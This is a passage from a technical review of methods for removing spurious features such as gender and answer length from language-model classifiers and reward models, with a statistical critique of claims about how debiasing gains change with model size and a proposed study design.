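SHIFT ablates features after a classifier has learned to use them, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) ablates unwanted directions during training. At each training step, it projects those directions out of the activations, using the same kind of projection as the CLIP method described earlier, and later layers compute their answer from what remains. For the biographies, this would remove the gender directions. The model could then use gender only through whatever the projection missed, so training on the ambiguous set would reward using profession. Retraining a probe after SHIFT relies on the same principle, but concept ablation fine-tuning also updates the language model's own weights.

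The finished model runs without the projection, so its activations are not altered in use, whereas SHIFT has to keep its features at zero. The disadvantage is that the gender directions are present again, and any reliance on them from before fine-tuning may remain. As with SHIFT, somebody has to identify the unwanted directions first, but the method needs no examples of male nurses or female professors.

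Developers can also change the fine-tuning data. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, rewrite examples until the spurious feature *B* provides no information about the answer *Y*:

IG(Y, B) = H(Y) − H(Y | B) = 0

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and H(Y | B) is the uncertainty that remains once *B* is known. In an ambiguous set with equal numbers of professors and nurses, H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y | B) is 0, so gender provides 1 bit of information about profession. Rewriting half of the biographies in each profession to the other gender would reduce this to zero. The method in effect creates the missing biographies of male nurses and then retrains on balanced data.

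Sun and colleagues use an automatic method to find candidate spurious features and Llama-3.1-8B to do the rewriting. They then fine-tuned both that model and Gemma-2-9B on the new data. HANS and PAWS are the tests from the previous section in which word overlap is misleading, and scores are in per cent:

| Model | Training data | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 84.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
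| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewritten | 83.8 | 72.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 76.2 | 65.5 | 57.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewritten | 75.7 | 67.0 | 60.5 |

The gains are 1.5 to 3.4 points, larger than the variation between runs, and performance on ordinary sentence pairs drops by half a point. The two models are about the same size and come from different families, so the difference between them is not evidence about scaling. HANS is also not balanced across all four groups, because every pair in it has high overlap.

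With the original data, both models score lower on HANS than the 71.4 per cent BERT-large scored in Tu and colleagues' experiments, although they have more than 20 times as many parameters. The amount of training data may explain this, since a larger model doesn't necessarily make up for missing counterexamples. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 examples from MultiNLI instead of 393,000, and a random sample of that size would contain only about 18 of the 727 counterexamples that teach a model not to rely on overlap.

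### Reward models

A reward model assigns a score *r* to an answer, and developers use the scores to train another model to write better answers. In the usual formulation, the probability that answer 1 is better than answer 2 is

P(1 beats 2) = σ( r₁ − r₂ )

where σ is the same function as in the probe. Human raters often prefer long, well-formatted answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length or bold text even when the content is wrong. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, try to remove five such features: length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of words in the answer that also occur in the question.

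For each feature, they compute the rank correlation between the feature and every neuron's activation across 500 examples. They then fix the *k* neurons with the most positive correlations and the *k* with the most negative at their median values. These neurons now have the same values for both answers, so differences in their activations can't affect r₁ − r₂.

They applied this to GRM, which has 2 billion parameters and builds on Gemma 2, and to FsfairX, which they list at 7 billion and which builds on Llama 3. A 70-billion-parameter model called INF serves only as a reference. The test, RewardBench, contains pairs of answers with a known better one. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the pairs where the better answer has less of the spurious feature:

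| Feature | GRM (2B), before and after | FsfairX (7B), before and after | Pairs implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.34 → 89.42 | 77.93 → 78.02 | 1,210 |
| Paragraphs | 90.68 → 89.61 | 75.63 → 74.91 | 279 |
| Overlap with the question | 89.88 → 90.27 | 82.49 → 83.27 | 257 |
| Exclamation marks | 85.57 → 85.57 | 71.13 → 72.16 | 97 |
| Bold text | 100 → 100 | 66.67 → 66.67 | 3 |

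The last column is an inferred count, the smallest number of pairs that would produce all the percentages. If it is right, the improvement on length comes from a single pair in each model, and so does FsfairX's improvement on exclamation marks. The test therefore provides hardly any evidence that the method reduces these biases at either model size. The test is also unbalanced, but reporting the two kinds of pair separately makes up for that.

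Shinoda and colleagues got a clearer result from a larger sample, in which the reward models chose the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. They counted how often the chosen answer had more of each feature than the rejected one. For GRM, the share fell from 54.9 to 51.7 per cent for length, from 55.9 to 52.1 for paragraphs and from 67.6 to 61.9 for exclamation marks, while overlap and bold text changed by half a point or less. For FsfairX, no feature changed by more than about one point, and four of the five rose slightly.

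The method therefore had more effect on the smaller model, but size is a poor explanation. Shinoda and colleagues chose *k* separately for each model by searching for the best settings on the 500 examples, and so fixed 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7 per cent of the total) but only 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085 per cent). The models also come from different families and were trained on different preference data.

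Length bias doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size either. The gap between accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer and accuracy on pairs where it is shorter is 0.6 points for the 2B model, 17.2 for the 7B model and 1.0 for the 70B model. A much simpler correction for length also worked better on FsfairX. Subtracting 0.001 from the score for every character raised accuracy from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent on pairs where the better answer is shorter, and lowered it from 95.1 to 93.5 per cent on pairs where it is longer. If the two kinds of pair counted equally, accuracy would rise by 2.8 points for FsfairX and not at all for GRM, which had almost no length bias to correct.

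Shinoda and colleagues also trained language models on the reward models' choices and compared their answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, using a win rate that adjusts for length. These are the rates, in per cent:

| Reward model | Llama-3-8B trained on its choices | Gemma-2-9B trained on its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | 37.5 | 58.8 |
| GRM, debiased | 41.9 | 59.2 |
| FsfairX (7B) | 37.8 | 55.3 |
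| FsfairX, debiased | 39.5 | 57.8 |
| INF (70B) | 40.6 | 59.0 |

With debiasing, the small reward models train language models about as well as the 70B one does. But the smaller reward model gains more when training Llama (4.4 points against 1.7), and the larger one gains more when training Gemma (2.4 against 0.4). GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, and its ratings may also be biased by style.

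## Working out whether gains grow or shrink with size

A debiasing method can improve a larger model by fewer percentage points and still leave it with fewer errors. Whether gains grow or shrink with size therefore depends on the measure, and in the biography results the answer differs from one measure to another.

### Four measures of gain

Let P₀ be the original classifier's profession accuracy on the balanced set, P₁ its accuracy after debiasing and P* the oracle's accuracy. W₀ and W₁ are the worst-group accuracies before and after debiasing. With everything in per cent, the measures are

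raw gain = P₁ − P₀

share of the gap closed = 100 · (P₁ − P₀) / (P* − P₀)

remaining error = 100 − P₁

worst-group gain = W₁ − W₀

| Measure | Question it answers | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | How many more people in a hundred does the classifier get right? | How biased the original classifier was |
| Share of the gap closed | How much of the improvement from training on balanced data does the method achieve? | How good the oracle is |
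| Remaining error | How often is the debiased classifier still wrong? | Errors that have nothing to do with gender |
| Worst-group gain | How much does the lowest group accuracy rise? | Which profession the original classifier happened to favour |

*SAEBench* scores SAEs by the share of the gap closed, on the grounds that this allows fair comparisons between models as well as between tasks. In an appendix, the researchers compare SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of it with random weights. The SAEs from the random network did better on a related score, which measures whether ablation damages one probe and spares the others. The researchers warn against taking this as a real advantage, because probes on the random network were much less accurate to begin with. They say the same problem can distort comparisons of the share of the gap closed. It could affect a comparison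 between Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-9B, because although both are trained models, their original classifiers also start from different accuracies.

### The same results on each measure

The table shows the four measures calculated from Yin and colleagues' results. Each cell gives the values for Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

| Method | Raw gain (points) | Share of the gap closed (%) | Remaining error (%) | Worst-group gain (points) |
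|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 26.6, 3.2, 6.3 | 86, 13, 25 | 11.5, 27.2, 22.9 | 51.6, 39.6, 44.5 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 31.2, 24.6, 25.2 | 100, 96, 101 | 6.9, 5.8, 4.0 | 64.6, 88.3, 66.9 |
| CircuitLasso | 28.6, 7.9, 10.7 | 92, 31, 43 | 9.5, 22.5, 18.5 | 51.4, 46.4, 46.4 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 32.3, 25.5, 26.1 | 104, 100, 105 | 5.8, 4.9, 3.1 | 64.3, 88.8, 68.1 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 21.4, 20.5, 23.9 | 69, 80, 96 | 16.7, 9.9, 5.3 | 43.3, 82.7, 68.1 |

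One could argue that the gains from retrained SHIFT shrink, stay level or grow with model size, depending on the measure. From the smallest model to the largest, its raw gain falls by 6.0 points, the share of the gap it closes hardly changes, and its remaining error falls by more than a third. Its worst-group gain peaks at the middle size but is still 2.3 points higher at the largest than at the smallest.

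Without retraining, SHIFT does worse on both Gemma models than on Pythia-70M by all four measures. But it does better on Gemma-2-9B than on Gemma-2-2B by all four, so even here the results don't fall steadily with size. Concept bottleneck probing closes more of the gap with each increase in model size.

Even for a single quantity, the choice of scale can change which model gains most. Going from 90 to 95 per cent and going from 60 to 65 per cent are both raw gains of 5 points, but the first halves the errors and the second removes only an eighth of them. Log-odds, ln(P / (100 − P)), give more weight to changes near 100 per cent. On that scale, the gain from retrained SHIFT is 2.12 on Pythia-70M, 1.96 on Gemma-2-2B and 2.29 on Gemma-2-9B, so the largest model now has the largest gain.

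### Higher starting points

The change in raw gain between two models is the change in P₁ minus the change in P₀. From Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B, P₀ rises by 8.9 points, from 61.9 to 70.8 per cent.

| Method | Change in P₁ | Change in P₀ | Change in raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | −11.4 | +8.9 | −20.3 |
| SHIFT, retrained | +2.9 | +8.9 | −6.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | +11.4 | +8.9 | +2.5 |

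The raw gain from retrained SHIFT thus falls only because the larger model starts with higher accuracy, and the debiased classifier still improves with size. Without retraining, the gain falls by 20.3 points. The higher starting accuracy accounts for 8.9 of these, and the other 11.4 come from lower accuracy after ablation.

When a method closes the whole gap, its raw gain equals the gap, P* − P₀. The gap depends on how biased the original classifier was and how good the oracle is, but not on the method. Any method that matched the oracle on all three models would therefore show the same decline as retraining on balanced data. The raw gain is the right measure for someone deciding whether debiasing a particular classifier is worth the effort, but its trend is weak evidence of how well the method works on larger models.

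The share of the gap corrects for the starting point but makes the result depend on the oracle. The word-deletion experiments suggested that an oracle can score almost four points too low. If a better oracle on Gemma-2-9B scored four points higher, retrained SHIFT's share would drop from 101 to 87 per cent. An error this large on one model alone would create an apparent trend. The same change would lower the share for SHIFT without retraining only from 25 to 22 per cent.

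### Two results for the same model

Marks and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both ran SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, using the same layer. Their results differ by amounts comparable to the differences between model sizes:

| Measure on Gemma-2-2B | Marks and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Difference between teams | Change from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, raw gain | 8.3 | 3.2 | 5.1 | +3.1 |
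| SHIFT, share of the gap | 30 | 13 | 18 | +13 |
| SHIFT, worst-group gain | 31.8 | 39.6 | 7.8 | +4.9 |
| Retrained, raw gain | 27.3 | 24.6 | 2.7 | +0.6 |
| Retrained, share of the gap | 100 | 96 | 4 | +5 |
| Retrained, worst-group gain | 74.7 | 88.3 | 13.6 | −21.4 |

The last column uses only the figures of Yin and colleagues, since the other team didn't test Gemma-2-9B. For raw gain, the difference between the teams exceeds the change with size, both with and without retraining. The choice of team also changes the trend for SHIFT, whose raw gains fall and then rise (26.6, 3.2 and 6.3 points) with the newer result for the middle model, but fall at every step (26.6, 8.3 and 6.3) with the older one. The comparison is better when both Gemma results come from one team, but a pattern that depends on a single run is weak evidence of a trend.

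SHIFT's accuracy (76.0 against 72.8 per cent) could differ because the teams selected different SAE features. That choice can't explain why the original classifier's accuracy on its worst group is 18.2 per cent in one paper and 4.1 in the other, because that classifier doesn't use an SAE. The teams must have drawn different biographies, trained the probe differently or started from different random seeds.

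Worst-group accuracy is especially sensitive to such choices. The published scores imply that accuracy on the two non-stereotypical groups is about 18 and 53 per cent in the older run, and 4 and 76 per cent in the newer one, so the newer classifier favours one profession much more strongly. Training on the ambiguous set does little to prevent this, because the original classifier separates male professors from female nurses almost perfectly and many thresholds therefore fit the training data about equally well. Biographies of male nurses and female professors contain conflicting evidence, so the classifier's scores for them tend to lie near the middle, where a small shift in the threshold changes many predictions.

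This also explains most of the peak in worst-group gain on Gemma-2-2B. The three models' worst-group scores range over 20.3 points at the start, but are within 3.4 points of each other after SHIFT and retraining. The threshold has less effect on average accuracy on male nurses and female professors (*b*), because a gain for one profession partly offsets the loss for the other. The gain in *b* is 66.6 points on Pythia-70M, 51.7 on Gemma-2-2B and 52.1 on Gemma-2-9B, so it is smaller on both larger models and does not peak at the middle size.

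The two papers' scores for Pythia-70M nearly all agree, probably because one team reused the other's numbers. The papers have five classifiers in common, with three scores each. For Pythia-70M, 14 of the 15 scores are identical to the last decimal, and only the oracle's worst-group score differs, at 91.9 per cent in the older paper and 91.4 in the newer one. For Gemma-2-2B, only one of the 15 is identical. Yin and colleagues don't say that they copied the Pythia-70M scores, and rerunning the released code with the same seed could also reproduce them. Either way, the agreement doesn't independently confirm the scores. If they did copy them, their comparison of Pythia-70M with the Gemma models also compares one team's work with another's.

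### How much is chance

The binomial formula used earlier gives the standard error of a single accuracy. A raw gain compares two classifiers on the same *N* biographies, so its standard error is

√( (d − g²) / N )

where *g* is the gain and *d* is the share of biographies that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right, both written as fractions. Nobody has published *d*, but the changes in *a* and *b* set a minimum. SHIFT lowers *a* on Gemma-2-2B by 24.7 points and raises *b* by 31.1, so *d* is at least 0.279.

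The size of the balanced set is also unknown, so the table gives approximate standard errors for test sets of 1,000 biographies (the size *SAEBench* uses) and 4,000. It uses the minimum values of *d* and treats the two results in each row as independent.

| Comparison | Difference (points) | Standard error, N = 1,000 | Standard error, N = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original worst group on Gemma-2-2B, between teams | 14.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
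| SHIFT's accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, between teams | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SHIFT's raw gain, Gemma-2-2B against Gemma-2-9B | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Retrained SHIFT's raw gain, Gemma-2-2B against Gemma-2-9B | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Retrained SHIFT's raw gain, Pythia-70M against Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The choice of test biographies can't explain the 14.1-point disagreement, which would be within two standard errors only if each group had fewer than about 40 biographies. Most of the disagreement must come from how the teams drew the training data or trained the probe, which the binomial formula doesn't account for. Repeated runs would measure this variation, but neither team reports any for the biographies, though Yin and colleagues ran their circuit benchmark three times.

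The binomial errors are therefore too small. Even so, they are large enough that the 0.6-point difference between the two Gemma models after retraining can't be distinguished from sampling error. The 3.1-point difference without retraining could be real if the test set was large, but the two teams' runs on Gemma-2-2B differ by more than that. Only the drop from Pythia-70M to the Gemma models clearly exceeds the sampling error, and size is just one of the things that changed between them.

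### What else changes with size

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable source of SHIFT's scores | Marks and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
| Layer the probe reads | Penultimate of 6 | Layer 22 of 26 | Not reported |
| Reason for that layer | Accuracy on ambiguous biographies | Worst generalisation of the original classifier | Not reported |
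| SAE design | ReLU with a penalty on total activation | JumpReLU | JumpReLU |
| SAE features per entry of the activation | 64 | About 7 | Reported as 8 |
| SAE for the embeddings | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Features selected for SHIFT | 55 | 65 | 71 |

ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, whereas JumpReLU uses the learned threshold described at the start. The two collections of SAEs also take their inputs from different points in the model. The Pythia-70M SAEs use the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts, while the Gemma-2-2B SAEs use the attention part's values just before its final projection and the feed-forward part's output after a normalisation step. Ablating one feature is therefore not quite the same operation in the two models.

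The dictionary size for Gemma-2-9B is unclear. Yin and colleagues say that the Gemma SAEs have eight times as many features as the activation has dimensions, but the ratio for Gemma-2-2B is 7.1, with 16,384 features. If the Gemma-2-9B dictionary also has 16,384 features, its ratio is 4.6. Each feature would then have to cover more of what the larger model represents, which could make it harder to remove gender without also removing profession.

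The two teams probably also had different people judge the features. The feature skyline showed that changing at most three ablated features on Gemma-2-2B can change accuracy by 4.8 points, so two careful judges who disagreed about a few features could produce the whole 3.2-point difference between the teams' results. Neither paper reports how well two people would agree on which features to ablate.

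Some of these differences affect SHIFT but not other methods. Concept bottleneck probing, for example, needs neither an SAE nor a judge of features, so its rising share of the gap is better evidence of an effect of the model than SHIFT's falling share. However, the model family, the training text and the layer still change along with size.

### How far the sparse autoencoder moves the result

Keeping the model fixed and changing only the SAE shows how much depends on the SAE. *SAEBench* does this with more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Its spurious-correlation score is the share of the gap closed after ablating the features with the largest effect on a probe for the spurious property. Four of its eight tasks use pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious feature, and the other four use pairs of product categories, with review sentiment as the spurious feature.

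On Gemma-2-2B, the best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. The researchers report that it beat other designs by 30 to 40 per cent on some measures, including this one. The ReLU design, which the Pythia-70M dictionaries in the biography experiments use, did worst.

When the researchers increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 features to 16,000 and then 65,000, the share of the gap closed at a fixed number of ablations fell for most designs, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. They suggest that a large dictionary splits one concept among many narrow features. A single feature for female-related words might become separate ones for pronouns, names and family roles, so ablating 20 features would remove less of the gender information. The decline persisted for most designs when they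 ablated up to 500 features, so the limit on ablations doesn't fully explain the decline.

SAE scores also depend on sparsity and the amount of training. For SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that two newer designs scored best with between 20 and 100 active features per token. On average, the SAEs reached 85 per cent of their final score after about 20 million tokens, a tenth of their training.

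Their Pythia-70M results give an idea of the size of these effects. Accuracy was 79 per cent with older SAEs at two late layers and 90 per cent with a single newer SAE. If the starting accuracy was 59 per cent and the oracle's was about 93, as for Marks and colleagues, the older SAEs closed 59 per cent of the gap and the newer one closed 91 per cent. This 32-point difference on the same model is more than twice the difference between SHIFT's shares on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

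These results don't explain why ablation works worse on the Gemma models. The Pythia-70M dictionaries use the weakest design and have more features than the Gemma-2-2B dictionary. Both differences should lower the score, yet SHIFT closes far more of the gap on Pythia-70M. Either something else is responsible, or the rankings differ between models. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since the Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on Gemma-2-2B disappeared on Pythia-160M. *SAEBench* attributes this to the smaller model's weaker representation of professions and demographic groups.

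They also scored Gemma Scope SAEs for three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. This comparison is cleaner than the biography experiments because the models belong to one family and their SAEs to one collection. In both models, larger dictionaries closed less of the gap, and overall performance varied substantially between layers. The scores appear only in graphs, and two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the variation between layers shows that comparing model sizes requires testing more than one layer per model.

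### What three points can support

Suppose the gain changes by a constant amount each time the model becomes ten times larger:

gain = α + β · log₁₀(parameters)

When parameter counts exclude embeddings, the best-fitting slope β for retrained SHIFT's raw gain is −2.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters (95 per cent confidence interval −12.6 to +7.6). For SHIFT without retraining, the slope is −8.6 (−48 to +31). For the share of the gap closed by retrained SHIFT, it is −0.2 (−23 to +23). All three intervals include zero, so each measure could rise or fall as models grow.

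The intervals are so wide because a line has two parameters, and three points leave only one degree of freedom to estimate the scatter. The standard error must therefore be multiplied by 12.7, compared with about 2 for a large sample.

Because the model sizes are unevenly spaced, the fitted line also has to pass almost exactly through Pythia-70M. If that model's gain were one point higher, the line at that size would rise by 0.97 points. The slope is therefore little more than a comparison between Pythia-70M and the two Gemma models, and the estimated effect of size includes the effects of any other differences between the Pythia and Gemma families.

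Extrapolation makes this worse. At a trillion parameters, 120 times the size of Gemma-2-9B, the line for retrained SHIFT predicts a raw gain of 19 points, with an interval from −15 to 53. That interval covers nearly every possible result, since even a classifier that starts out using only gender can't gain more than 50 points on the balanced set. The line for SHIFT without retraining falls to zero at about 17 billion parameters and predicts a loss of 15 points at a trillion, although the measured gain rose between the two Gemma models.

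A linear trend can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent and retrained SHIFT already matches the oracle on all three models. Its raw gain on larger models would depend mainly on whether their original classifiers were less biased. That bias could fall abruptly, for instance if a larger model represented profession so clearly that a probe no longer relied on gender. It could also depend on the probe's settings, such as the batch size.

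### A study that could measure the trend

A proper test would use at least five sizes of one model family, all trained on the same data. The Pythia suite would still qualify without its 70M and 160M models, which are poor candidates because they represent some of the concepts weakly. The remaining six models range from 410M to 12B parameters.

The study would also need SAEs trained with the same recipe at every model size. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Gemma 3 models, may be suitable, but researchers should first check that it covers at least five sizes with the same design, training data and sparsity. If it doesn't, they could train their own. *SAEBench* provides a recipe that trains each SAE on 500 million tokens, though many of the benchmark's scores were close to their final level after 50 million.

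Even when SAEs are trained with the same recipe on every model, the number of features can either stay constant or grow with the model's width. Either choice could itself create a trend, so trying both would show whether the conclusion depends on it. It would also be sensible to test at least two SAE designs, since the best design for one model may not be the best for another.

The researchers should fix all other decisions in advance:

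- **Layer.** Test several layers at the same relative depths in every model, such as a half, two thirds and five sixths of the way through.
- **Selection.** Have the same judges rate features from all the models without knowing which model each feature comes from, and report how often they agree. The number of features they rate should follow from a rule, such as taking the top features until they account for a fixed share of the total effect.
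- **Ablation.** Report results over a range of numbers of ablated features, since larger models may need more.
- **Original classifier.** Use the same training settings throughout, then repeat the experiment with settings adjusted so that all the original classifiers are about equally biased. The comparison would show how much of a trend in raw gain comes from the starting point.
- **Comparisons.** Run retraining, concept bottleneck probing and word deletion on every model. Train an oracle on the same inputs as each debiased classifier.

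The eight tasks in *SAEBench* would be a reasonable start, along with some tasks whose spurious feature can't be captured by a short list of words. For a single task with 1,000 test examples and a gap of about 25 points, the share of the gap closed has a standard error of roughly 6 percentage points. Averaging over eight tasks would reduce this to about 2 percentage points if their errors were independent.

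Repeated runs should vary the sample of training biographies and the seeds of both the probe and the SAE. The two teams' results for retrained SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B suggest that raw gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With one run at each of the six Pythia sizes, the 95 per cent interval for the slope would extend about 4.6 points on either side of the estimate. Four runs per size would reduce this to about 2.3 points, just enough to distinguish a slope of −2.5 from zero.

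More runs can't remove every source of error. One model may be unusually easy or hard to debias for reasons that have nothing to do with its size, and all the runs on it would share that deviation. A suitable analysis would therefore separate the two kinds of variation:

gain(i, s, r) = αᵢ + β · log₁₀(parameters of s) + uₛ + e(i, s, r)

Here *i* is the task, *s* the model and *r* the run. The term αᵢ allows tasks to differ in difficulty, uₛ is the deviation specific to each model, and *e* is the variation between runs. More runs and tasks reduce the error from *e*, but only more models reduce the error from uₛ. Treating every run as an independent observation would make the interval for β too narrow.

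The researchers should choose one main measure before seeing any results, and publish the accuracy of the original classifier, the debiased classifier and the oracle on each of the four groups. Readers could then calculate the other measures and check whether they lead to the same conclusion. Repeating the study on a second family of models would test whether the slope holds beyond the first. Even a precise slope would apply only to the range of sizes studied, so a claim about much larger models would need data from at least one of them.
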